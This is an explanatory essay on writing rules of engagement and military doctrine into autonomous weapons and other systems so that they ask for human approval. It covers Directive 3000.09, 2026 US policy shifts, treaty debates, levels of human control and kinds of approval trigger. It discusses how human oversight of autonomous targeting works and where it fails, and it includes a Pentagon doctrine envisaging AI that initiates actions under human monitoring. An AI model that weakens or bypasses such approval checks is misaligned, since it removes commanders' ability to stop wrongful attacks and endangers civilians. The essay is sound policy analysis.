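# Writing military doctrine and rules of engagement into autonomous systems so that they ask for human approval

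## How do armed forces already tell people when to ask before acting?

Armed forces set out in advance which decisions subordinates may make alone and which require someone more senior. They write these rules into manuals, orders for particular operations and individual commanders' standing instructions, and they train people to follow them. Engineers are now trying to build the same division into autonomous systems, so that a machine acts alone in most situations but stops for a human decision in listed exceptions. The hardest case is the autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Unarmed drones, civilian robots, automated cars and software agents raise much the same problem.

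The central device is the approval trigger, a condition written down in advance that, when met, requires the system to get a human decision before acting. People used such conditions with each other before autonomous systems existed. For example, a sea captain sets a very similar condition when he tells the night watch to wake him if another ship will pass within a thousand yards.

### Who may decide what

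Doctrine is a force's published principles and procedures for carrying out operations. Rules of engagement (ROE) are narrower. They are orders from a competent authority stating when, where, against whom and how force may be used. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in the handbook that U.S. Army lawyers carry, lists political aims, such as avoiding escalation or influencing world opinion, alongside international law as a basis for ROE. ROE may therefore prohibit attacking a lawful target. Because the law of war alone doesn't determine the ROE for an operation, someone has to supply them, and they may change quickly in the first days. British, Canadian, Australian and American drafters wrote the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) to give different countries a common framework.

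American forces follow standing rules, most of them secret, that the Secretary of Defense approves. Lower commanders write their own rules for their missions, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff require these to comply with the rules of every commander above them. Software would need to distinguish two kinds of additions to the standing rules. The first kind covers weapons and tactics that are prohibited until the President, the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander (the officer in charge of a whole region or function) authorizes them. The second kind, which junior commanders may adopt, only adds restrictions. Where no measure applies, according to *Rules of Engagement*, a commander may generally use any available weapon or tactic, with reasonable force, without getting permission first.

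Engagement authority is the power, held by a named person or post, to approve a given kind of attack. The U.S. Army's (2020) manual on air and missile defence gives this power to the commander of the joint force, who may delegate it. The level can differ by target, so one post may approve shots at ballistic missiles while a much more junior one approves shots at small drones. When an air battle intensifies, authority may also pass down as far as the leader of a team operating Avenger, a short-range air defence system.

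Decisions about a strike move up the chain of command as the expected harm to civilians rises. Before a planned strike, staff estimate how many civilians it would probably kill or injure, and the orders for the operation can set how much expected harm each level of command may accept. With invented figures, a brigade commander might approve a strike with an estimate of zero, a theatre commander might approve one with an estimate of up to five, and the defence minister would decide on anything higher. Real thresholds vary between operations, and governments seldom publish them. A threshold only sets who decides and does not determine whether a strike is lawful.

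Much of the rest of the ROE depends on a few terms that describe the target. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against one's own side or against people and property it has undertaken to protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against them. *Rules of Engagement* adds that "imminent" need not mean immediate, and that personnel at any level may judge whether force is imminent from all the facts they know at the time. A hostile act or hostile intent permits self-defence, and unit commanders keep that right whatever else their orders restrict. A declared hostile force is a group that the proper authority has declared hostile. Troops may attack its members for belonging to it, without waiting for a hostile act or hostile intent, but may never attack those who are surrendering or out of the fight through wounds or sickness.

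Hostile intent is much harder for a machine to identify than membership of a declared force, which is at least a question of recognition. Hostile intent has no fixed list of signs, and people find it hard to identify too. The Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021) argues that imprecise definitions in the American rules have left many soldiers, commanders and military lawyers with an incomplete grasp of individual self-defence. Allies also disagree, so an engineer will find several definitions of hostile intent. Gaston (2017) describes European states whose narrow reading of self-defence can leave their soldiers less able to respond to ambiguous threats.

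Positive identification means establishing what a target is from its own observed characteristics, such as its appearance, its electronic emissions or its reply to an identification signal. When air defenders cannot do this, the U.S. Army has them fall back on procedural identification, which sorts aircraft by where, when, how high and in what direction they fly. They usually combine the two methods. A computer can check some of the conditions for calling an aircraft hostile, such as failure to send a friendly code, but others require judgement, such as whether the aircraft appears to be "in an attack posture".

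### Weapons control status

Air defence has the tidiest version of all this, because the shots are fast and friendly aircraft share the sky with enemy ones. A commander sets a weapons control status (hold, tight or free) that fixes how freely units may fire, and can set it for a particular area and time, a type of weapon or a type of aircraft. Under weapons hold, units may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Under weapons tight, which is the normal setting, they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile under the current ROE. Under weapons free they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Laid out by what the unit knows about the aircraft, the U.S. Army definitions come to this:

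| Status | Identified as hostile | Unidentified | Positively friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Only on order | Only on order | No |
| Tight | May fire | No | No |
| Free | May fire | May fire | No |

Self-defence is allowed in every row. The middle column shows that an unidentified aircraft is protected under "tight" but is a permitted target under "free". A commander who changes the order from "tight" to "free" therefore shifts the burden of proof from showing that an aircraft is hostile to showing that it is friendly.

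A second setting governs who has to agree. In centralised control a unit must request permission from a higher level for each engagement. In decentralised control the higher level watches and steps in by exception, for instance to stop two units firing at the same target. When a unit has lost all communications, it goes over to what the manual calls autonomous operations. Its commander then takes full responsibility, still bound by the existing ROE, the last weapons control status and any earlier directives. (The word "autonomous" here describes people who have been cut off, and has nothing to do with machines.)

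How often a unit asks before firing depends heavily on how much time it has. Patriot, a long-range missile system, typically fires at aircraft on orders passed down by voice and data link. Avenger crews facing small drones don't have time to send a request up the chain of command, so the U.S. Army delegates the decision to fire to the lowest level and relies on rules set beforehand. The U.S. Air Force also allows delegation, but has the area air defence commander specify the conditions and limits within which lower control posts may use his authority, based on the threat and the complexity of the engagements.

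### Lists of things the boss must hear about

Weapons control status covers one kind of decision. Two older practices cover whatever a commander happens to care about.

A ship's captain has to sleep, so captains leave standing orders for the officer on watch, and night orders that adjust them for the next few hours. According to Ocean Navigator (2001), the usual reasons for calling the captain are mechanical failure, poor visibility, and another vessel whose closest point of approach (the smallest distance there will be between the two ships if both hold course and speed) is below a set limit. The orders for a research ship at the University of Washington add ice, derelicts, possible weather damage, and any other emergency or situation in which the officers are in doubt. The last entry covers situations the captain did not foresee, but it depends on the officer recognizing that he is in doubt.

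A U.S. Navy training presentation, *Opinions of the MIB*, shows such a list failing. It sets out a mishap investigation board's findings on the conduct of a ship's officers. In the night orders, the captain had loosened his own standing orders so that he would get no calls about ships on opposite courses or in overtaking situations, as long as their closest point of approach would exceed 1,000 yards. He asked for good judgement and added "just don't hit anybody". *Opinions of the MIB* points out that the officer of the deck, who was in charge of the watch, did not follow even the relaxed rule. He failed to call the captain about contacts that would pass inside 1,000 yards, and failed to call when in doubt. This is a single, briefly described case, but the limit was a number that a watch officer can read off a radar plot, so a clear trigger is evidently not enough to ensure a call. The captain's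 edit also suggests that a senior person who gets too many calls will raise the threshold, and may do it at night and in a hurry.

On land and in joint headquarters, the equivalent is the list of commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs), the information a commander has named as critical to making timely decisions. Joint Staff J7's *Commander’s Critical Information Requirements (CCIRs)* (2020), which collects a training team's observations of American headquarters and is not official policy, divides them into questions about the adversary and the environment and those about one's own forces. Staffs draft them during planning, and the commander approves them. A good CCIR is tied to a decision. For example, if the commander may have to commit the reserve, the staff work out what he would need to know to do so, and that becomes the requirement.

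Joint Staff J7 separates commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs) from "wake-up criteria", which are events the commander wants to hear about immediately even though no major decision depends on them. A captain's call list includes both. The distinction seems useful for machines, because a system that reports an event and continues needs a different design from one that must stop and wait for a reply.

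The paper also warns that when a headquarters keeps demanding information about decisions it has already delegated, it burdens its subordinates with reports, slows them down and distracts itself from its own work. Some commanders doubt that a list of events is the right form. One former combatant commander quoted in the paper called CCIRs "more a philosophy of command and feedback" than a hard set of reporting requirements. Spinuzzi's *CCIR for Complex and Uncertain Environments* found that commanders fighting insurgencies had developed requirements that often directly contradicted doctrine. A list works best when commanders can foresee their decisions, which they often can't do in a counterinsurgency.

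### What people add to the page

Troops rarely see the full ROE. They carry a short version, often on a pocket card, which is enough because they also rely on their training and judgment.

The U.S. Army first builds competence through schooling, progressively harder drills and certification, so a crew has met many of the awkward cases before they matter. People also rely on shared context. Command systems share information automatically, but the Army concedes that poorly matched systems and conflicting data put "a greater premium" on human cognition to turn that information into understanding. People check their understanding too, for example by briefing an order back to the officer who gave it. At sea, Seaways' *Captain's Column* says mates should know where the red lines are and understand the reasons for them. An officer who knows why the captain set a limit of a thousand yards can tell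 when that distance is too short.

Armed forces also use commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when orders do not fit events. The U.S. Army uses it because no commander can specify the task, purpose and end state for every contingency. A subordinate who understands the intent may depart from the letter of an order to serve its purpose, which the Army calls disciplined initiative. For example, if a lieutenant is ordered to guard a bridge so that a convoy can cross, and the convoy goes to a ford instead, he should move his platoon to the ford. But the Army also requires subordinates to understand the ROE before they use initiative, so the lieutenant's freedom to move his platoon does not give him permission to shell a village by the ford.

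Software has little of this unless someone puts it there. People wrote the pocket card for readers who already knew the rest of the system, so a machine given only the card lacks that knowledge.

### Handing the practice to a machine

People debating autonomous weapons usually distinguish two arrangements for human control. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, classes the automatic modes of Patriot and of Aegis, the U.S. Navy's shipboard air defence system, as on the loop. Both modes date from the 1980s and exist because a large raid would overwhelm human operators. CNAS reads the 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09,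 the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, as requiring neither arrangement. The two arrangements closely resemble centralised and decentralised control among human air defenders. Approval triggers combine them by letting the system act by itself for most purposes while requiring a person's approval in listed situations.

The American Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System shows why somebody might want that combination. It was a small munition that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack whatever matched its target library. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because leaders there thought the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search grew longer or wider. According to CNAS, a data link would have let the weapon request an operator's input, but it would also have added cost and a new weakness for an enemy to exploit.

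Vestner (2024), in *Rules of Engagement as Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using ROE to regulate how people and AI systems work together and how much control people have over the systems. To apply ROE in this way, a machine must do as the watch officer does and keep track of the rules, recognize when a situation requires approval, and request it in time.

Giving an autonomous system a list of situations in which it must ask means turning sentences written for trained people into constraints, which are machine-checkable statements that forbid, require or conditionally permit an action. "Within 1,000 yards" is easy to convert, but "when in doubt" is not. Recognizing those situations is a separate problem, because even a perfect rule about hospitals doesn't help a system that mistakes a hospital for a warehouse. Similarly, a watch officer may fail to call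 the captain because he never plotted the other ship, or he may plot it and still not wake the captain. Preventing the first failure requires better perception, while preventing the second requires a rule he cannot skip.

Whether there is time to ask depends on the response window, which runs from sending a request to the last moment when the answer can change the outcome. That moment may come after firing. On the order "hold fire", air defenders must stop even missiles already in flight, if the equipment allows it. An Avenger crew watching a small drone may have too little time for any request. A system can therefore fail to ask when required (a missed request), ask when not required (a needless request), or ask too late for the answer to matter. The officer of the deck failed to ask when required. The headquarters that Joint Staff J7 criticise cause the needless requests they receive. Reducing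 one kind of error tends to increase another, as the captain's night orders suggest.

Armed forces plan for unanswered requests by setting up backup channels, and the U.S. Army wants an alternate channel that does not depend on the primary one. If every channel fails, a human commander on the spot takes over the decision and is accountable for it afterwards. An uncrewed system has no such person aboard, so its designers and commanders have to choose before launch what it will do if the response window closes without a reply.

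## Do law and policy require a human to approve an autonomous system's actions?

Mostly they don't. American policy requires weapons to leave room for human judgment over the use of force, but a commander can exercise that judgment hours before a weapon finds its target. No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A military force that wants a person to approve each attack of a certain kind generally has to require this in its ROE or a commander's orders. American policy has one rule that works much like an approval trigger. During 2026, the White House, the Pentagon, Congress and diplomats in Geneva all considered what the rules should require.

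### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023) noted that the revision did not change this sentence, and that the phrase has been central to the American position at the United Nations. The directive's glossary defines "operating state" and "specific target group" but not appropriate judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version.

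Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that many officials misread the sentence as a rule that a human must be in the loop. His Pentagon office rewrote the directive, and he says it left out the words "human in the loop" on purpose. By human judgment he means an informed human decision before the use of force, made by someone who is accountable for it. He gives several examples, in which the decision moves further and further from the target:

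- Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has defended U.S. Navy ships since 1980, is normally under an operator's direct control. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode.
- A future air-to-air missile looks for its own target with a camera and recognition software after launch. A commander has authorized the use of force and an operator has fired the missile, but nobody can call it back.
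- A future uncrewed aircraft flies a mission against enemy bombers and launches missiles at them as it identifies them. The human judgment is the commander's decision to authorize the mission.

Unlike the Phalanx operator, who knows that something is coming at the ship, the commander in the last example has approved attacks on bombers that nobody has seen yet. Horowitz thinks this is enough, because the commander remains responsible for what the aircraft does. That makes clear who is accountable afterwards, but it doesn't give the commander a chance to refuse a particular shot, which is the purpose of an approval trigger. Horowitz expects more human oversight in cluttered surroundings, such as those an autonomous tank would face. He also notes one exception in American policy, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's promise of a human in the loop for all actions critical to carrying out the President's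 decisions on nuclear weapons.

The directive's definitions specify what a person has to choose. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who picks out four tanks on a screen and sends a missile after them is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator instead sends the missile to find any tank of that model in the valley, the weapon is autonomous. Homing missiles that lock on after launch still count as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets when it switches on. Whether such a missile engages only those targets depends on the procedures and on how far the enemy moves before the seeker switches on.

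### The clause on stopping or asking

The directive comes closest to requiring a weapon to ask for approval in its rule on the limits of an attack. Testing, training and doctrine must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other relevant constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

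Suppose an operator launches a munition to search a valley for half an hour. If it finds a missile launcher in the 29th minute but can't reach it until the 32nd, the clause requires it to break off or ask the operator. If it finds the launcher in the tenth minute, with time to reach it, the clause doesn't require it to ask. A bus stopped beside the launcher would change that only if somebody had made the presence of civilian vehicles one of the "operational constraints" and the munition could recognize a bus.

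A weapon can satisfy the clause by always breaking off the engagement instead of sending a request, so it doesn't need a data link. (The 2012 edition had a separate rule for lost communications, which the 2023 text omits.) The clause also leaves the designer to decide which operator should answer, how long the weapon should wait, and how it should detect that it can no longer do what the commander intended. The weapon can check time and area with a clock and a position fix, but these can't check the rest of the commander's intent.

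Most new autonomous weapon systems need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first review must verify that the design will stop or ask. The requirements for the second review don't repeat this check, but they do include realistic testing and proof that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment. The officials approve a type of weapon and its intended use, not individual attacks.

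Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, crewed ships or deployed drones by attacking objects rather than people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. A previously approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially.

The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms or autonomous cyber capabilities, so it gives no guidance on whether a surveillance drone should ask for approval before crossing a border. For the weapons it does cover, it calls for designers to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", and states that this doesn't mean never engaging. A weapon that stopped to ask for approval over every minor doubt might be very safe and still fail the standard.

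People who use these weapons must follow the applicable rules of engagement, so those rules can require human approval even when the directive does not.

### What changed in 2026

On 9 January the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued a new AI strategy. Human Rights Watch says the strategy apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment. Even if the strategy doesn't mention the requirement, it remained in force for at least some months afterward, since press reports still described the judgment clause as current policy in June, when the President ordered an update to Directive 3000.09. The strategy's section on "responsible AI", as quoted by Defense One (2026), covers a different subject from who approves an attack. It rejects "utopian idealism" and tells the department not to use models whose "ideological tuning" interferes with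 truthful answers.

Other parts of the strategy probably matter more. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not a statute, so on that description the board could waive parts of it. The strategy also requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". Suppliers might otherwise require human approval in their terms of sale, and at least one, Anthropic, has tried to insist on something similar. The Pentagon uses Anthropic's models on classified networks, and the two fell out over the company's position that the technology isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. If the law doesn't require approval,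 it seems that a supplier with an "any lawful use" contract couldn't require it either.

In April the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures by which American forces decide what to attack. It didn't publish the document, but Bloomberg obtained it and reported on it in June, in an article that NDTV carried. A new chapter on the future envisages a move from current human-in-the-loop systems, "in which a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It says that using AI requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them.

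When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This can be consistent with the chapter, because the official described current practice and the chapter describes a possible future. But no clause in Directive 3000.09 obliges the department to continue that practice. The assurance also depends on what counts as a "critical operational decision" and what counts as AI. Phalanx, for example, has selected and engaged targets in its automatic mode for decades, but the official presumably didn't have it in mind.

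If a person monitored attacks instead of initiating them, doing nothing would no longer prevent an attack. The person would have to notice a mistake and act before the weapon does. That requires somebody to be watching, and some evidence suggests the Pentagon hasn't always planned for it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, and four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets. The sample is small and includes surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons, and some of the projects were at an early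 stage.

On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. The deadline fell at the start of September. No report of a new edition seems to have appeared by early December, though the April doctrine shows that the Pentagon can change a policy of this kind without announcing it. The memorandum says that the update should ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That could turn out to mean very little, but read literally, it means a weapon would have to identify which decisions belong to a more senior post and refer them there. The 2023 directive requires nothing so specific.

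### The Senate's attempt to define judgment

Congress could prevent the department from waiving the requirement by writing it into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to do this in its draft of the annual defence authorization act, finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft kept the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment and specified some of what it involves. Operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or terminate its operation. The system must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also write the existing senior review into law, set up a repository for failures and near misses, and ban the use of autonomy or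 AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

Even this draft did not require a human to approve each attack, and it endorsed lethal autonomous weapons in general. Still, it was stricter than the directive. A missile that nobody can override after launch easily complies with the 2023 text as Horowitz reads it. It would be less likely to comply with a law that requires a method of intervention or termination, unless the final wording counted an automatic cut-off as one.

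The draft stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debate on it in the full Senate failed, 50 to 46. The House of Representatives passed its own version of the defence bill eight days later. *Defense Readout* (2026), a mid-November briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress doesn't enact a final bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the next Congress starts again under Democratic committee chairs. The provisions may well come back, since they largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the committee.

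In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to field these weapons, as The Straits Times reports in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* gives October 2027 as the target for establishing it.

### The argument between states

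Governments have debated autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers. In September 2026 the treaty's expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument. In November the review conference set two more years of work and left the legal form open, so the elements might become part of a binding treaty or something weaker. For now, the general law of war applies. It requires those who plan and decide on attacks to distinguish fighters from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm and take precautions, but it contains no express rule about approving a machine's choice of target.

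The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as a guardian of the law of war, argues that this isn't enough because the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike, and so may be unable to make the judgments that the law demands of people. Since 2021 it has called for binding rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use, with enough supervision for a person to step in and switch the weapon off in time. It doesn't ask for human approval of each attack by these weapons either.

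Many treaty supporters call for "meaningful human control". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, goes further and wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he calls "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant". The United States has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control". Horowitz explains that the phrase implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons allow, let alone unguided ones. For example, a pilot who fires a radar-guided missile at a distant aircraft often can't stop it afterward, yet few governments want to outlaw these missiles.

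The American objection seems strong against a demand for continuous control of every weapon. It is much weaker against the ICRC's limits on target, time and area, because Directive 3000.09 already assumes that commanders set such limits and that a weapon will stop or request human input when it can't keep to them. The remaining dispute is over whether such limits should bind every state or be left to each commander, and whether any limits would make it acceptable to let a weapon select people as targets.

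### From approving the target to approving the launch

Both the directive and most of the proposals for replacing it allow a person to approve a launch instead of a target. Unreliable communications also favor this approach, because a weapon that needs approval for each target is useless when it cannot contact anyone. Horowitz points out that electronic warfare in Ukraine can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and that American forces expect to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

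Someone who approves a target looks at one object and decides about it, whereas someone who approves a launch decides about everything the weapon will classify as a target, correctly or not, within a given area and time. If the area contains *n* harmless vehicles, and the weapon has a probability *p* of mistaking any one of them for a target, the chance of at least one mistake while searching the whole area is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assuming independent errors.

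The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System could search 62 square miles. If each square mile held five civilian trucks and the weapon misidentified one truck in a thousand (both invented figures), the chance of at least one false match among the 310 trucks would be about 27 percent. Searching a quarter of the area would reduce that to about 7 percent. An error rate that sounds excellent for a single truck can therefore be unacceptable for a whole search, which was the Pentagon's worry about this munition. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and real errors often are not. A weapon that mistakes one kind of fuel truck for a missile launcher will probably do so every time, and an enemy can exploit this by placing many of those trucks in the search area.

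To approve a launch responsibly, a commander therefore needs to know the target list, the weapon's error rate in that kind of terrain, and roughly what else is in the area. He also has to think of exceptions in advance. An operator who sees a bus next to a launcher on a screen can hold fire without any rule about buses. But a commander approving the search an hour earlier can protect the bus only by keeping the weapon out of places where buses go, or by writing a rule that it must break off or ask a human when it sees one.

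## Which situations should be listed in advance as needing approval?

People who draw up a list of approval triggers have to cover situations that no one has seen yet, such as a bus beside a launcher. They need a format for the entries and a way to find entries they wouldn't have thought of. They also have to decide what the system does in situations the list leaves out, and much of the disagreement is about that.

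### If-then rules and five levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, offer a format for such a list. They think any single rule for all weapons will be too loose or too strict. The Dutch government has argued that commanders exercise enough control when they plan an attack, but that control does little to protect civilians who wander into an area where a weapon has been circling for hours. A ban on all autonomy would outlaw Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, though few people object to machines that shoot down incoming rockets.

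They propose if-then rules instead. The "if" part covers the task, the place and the weapon. The task includes whether the weapon is defending or attacking, whether planners chose the target beforehand, and whether there are people in it. The place includes how quickly the surroundings change and whether civilians or friendly forces are there. For the weapon, they ask about abilities that make it harder to predict, such as loitering, learned behaviour and operating in a swarm. The "then" part assigns one of five levels of human control, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

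1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target, but can't attack until a human approves.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a human watches and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks within goals that people set beforehand, and nobody is involved after that.

One of their sample rules is roughly that if a weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are sufficiently structured, a human must supervise it and be able to override its choices (level 4).

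Level 1 or 2 is the default for every weapon and every use unless states have agreed internationally on an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest what the exceptions might be. Level 3 could be enough when planners have already picked the target, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It could also be enough for attacks on people or crewed vehicles in places without civilians, such as open sea or desert, where someone still has to check whether the enemy has surrendered or is wounded. Level 4 would be acceptable only for defence against objects. Their earlier paper, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, had allowed it for any weapon with exclusively defensive functions. The later wording excludes weapons that fire at people, even if their function is purely defensive.

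They reject level 5. But they count a salvo of missiles sent at one particular line of tanks as level 1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because the operator has still chosen the targets.

An approval request is level 3 control. A trigger moves a system working at level 4 or 5 to level 3 for one decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules mostly fix the level for a whole use of a weapon, but the facts in a rule's "if" part can change after launch, for instance when a fishing boat sails into an area that was empty an hour earlier. A system with approval triggers therefore has to keep checking those facts throughout the mission.

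### From 4,641 worries to 565 questions

An officer listing approval triggers can start from the risks collected in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) rather than from memory, which will mostly supply accidents he has heard of. The team did the study for the U.S. Navy at CNA, its federally funded research centre. They read almost 200 documents, including campaigns to ban autonomous weapons, military targeting doctrine, and papers on self-driving cars and facial recognition. From these they pulled out 4,641 possible risks, then deleted duplicates, risks that autonomy doesn't cause, risks unrelated to law or ethics, and anything that nobody could measure or test. That left 565 "risk elements", each phrased as a question, which they sorted into 13 categories.

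Some of the categories concern record-keeping, training, testing and shared vocabulary, and have little to do with approval. The most useful ones for writing triggers are command and control, human-machine teaming, the presence of protected people and objects, and the duration and geographic extent of the mission. They contain questions such as these, here reworded:

- Can the operator set a minimum confidence level that the system must reach before it acts without approval?
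- Can the system attack a target that has newly appeared and is on no list, without a human validating it?
- Can the system load rules of engagement that name situations in which it needs human guidance before going further?

An official turns a question into a contract requirement by rewriting it with "shall". For example, "Can the system recognize protective symbols such as a Red Cross?" becomes "The system shall recognize protective symbols such as a Red Cross." The official then marks each requirement as mandatory or desirable, and the government generally doesn't pay a supplier who misses a mandatory one. A commander can use the same questions as a checklist before a mission.

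The conversion takes judgement, although Stumborg and colleagues call it easy. The Red Cross requirement doesn't give a distance, a light level or an acceptable error rate, so a supplier could meet it with a system that recognizes only a clean flag at noon. Mechanically rewriting the second question in the list above produces "The system shall attack a newly appeared target without a human validating it", which is the opposite of what a cautious buyer wants. Somebody has to decide which answer to each question is desirable, and armed forces and campaigners would disagree on several of the 565. Some of the military experts who reviewed the list objected to elements that contradicted their own organizations' positions. CNA kept those elements because it was collecting concerns and had no authority to settle them.

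The team also declined to rank the elements. Importance depends on the operation, and the number of documents that mention a risk is a poor guide to how much it matters. For example, only two documents raised the ability to recognize a surrender. The 565 questions are best treated as a list to pick from, and the team describes them as things to consider, not as requirements for every system.

### Limits that shorten the list

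Some situations never need a trigger because a limit on the weapon prevents them. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, shows how to put into practice the limits on target, area, duration and scale that the ICRC has since called for. To limit a weapon's effects, for example, a commander has to know how many munitions it can use in an attack, and of what kind. Designers can add a fail-safe that makes the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it exceeds its limits or malfunctions. The force can also change the surroundings, for example by declaring an exclusion zone at sea or putting up barriers and warning signs on land.

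Limits on area and time are fairly easy to enforce. Limits on the type of target are less reliable, because a weapon recognizes targets by technical features such as heat, weight, speed or radio emissions, while the law protects people and objects partly according to what they are doing. A truck looks much the same whether it carries ammunition or villagers, and a soldier who has just surrendered gives off as much heat as before. Boulanin and colleagues therefore regard target profiles as insufficient by themselves, and they add that clearing civilians out of an area doesn't relieve commanders of their duty to judge each attack. People still stray into exclusion zones, and a trigger for human approval is useful for the cases that these limits miss.

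Someone with authority has to write all this down, and Vestner argues that it belongs in the rules of engagement. He thinks they can help armed forces apply international law to AI because they are "holistic, specific, and concrete yet flexible".

The history of Britain's Brimstone missile gives this some support. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, an early version worked only autonomously, searching for targets inside a box the operator had marked out. That was incompatible with the ROE for the campaign in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to modify the missile so that a person could pick the target with a laser. The ROE had in effect required human selection of targets, which no treaty did.

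The flexibility that Vestner likes also lets a commander loosen a rule of engagement as quickly as he can tighten it, as the ship's captain did with his night orders, and since most ROE are secret, outsiders wouldn't know. Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree on exceptions together partly to prevent that. But a treaty can't cover details like the local fishing fleet, so it's hard to see what could replace ROE for telling one system in one harbour when to ask for approval.

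### Kinds of trigger

The table sorts triggers into seven kinds by what the system has to detect. The numbers are invented, and the examples about the larger munition, the border, the expired approval and the new target are based on CNA's questions.

| Kind | The system must ask... | What it needs to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | before firing, or before using a larger munition than planned | Its own next action |
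| Type of target | before attacking any vehicle with people inside | What the object is |
| Place and time | before crossing a border, or when an approval is over an hour old | Its position and the time |
| Expected civilian harm | before any attack likely to hurt a civilian | Who is nearby, and how far the weapon's effects reach |
| Confidence in identification | when it is less than 95 percent sure of a target | How often it is wrong |
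| Departure from the plan | when a target appears that was on no list | The difference between the plan and events |
| Conflict between rules | when obeying one order means breaking another | That the orders clash |

Triggers based on actions, places and times are the most dependable, because the system can check them against its own controls, clock and position fix (though an enemy may falsify the fix). Triggers based on targets, civilians and confidence depend on perception, which can fail just when approval is most needed. Requiring the system to request approval before every irreversible action, such as firing a weapon, gives a person a chance to catch errors that the more specific triggers miss, such as a misjudged target, but it also produces requests when nothing is wrong.

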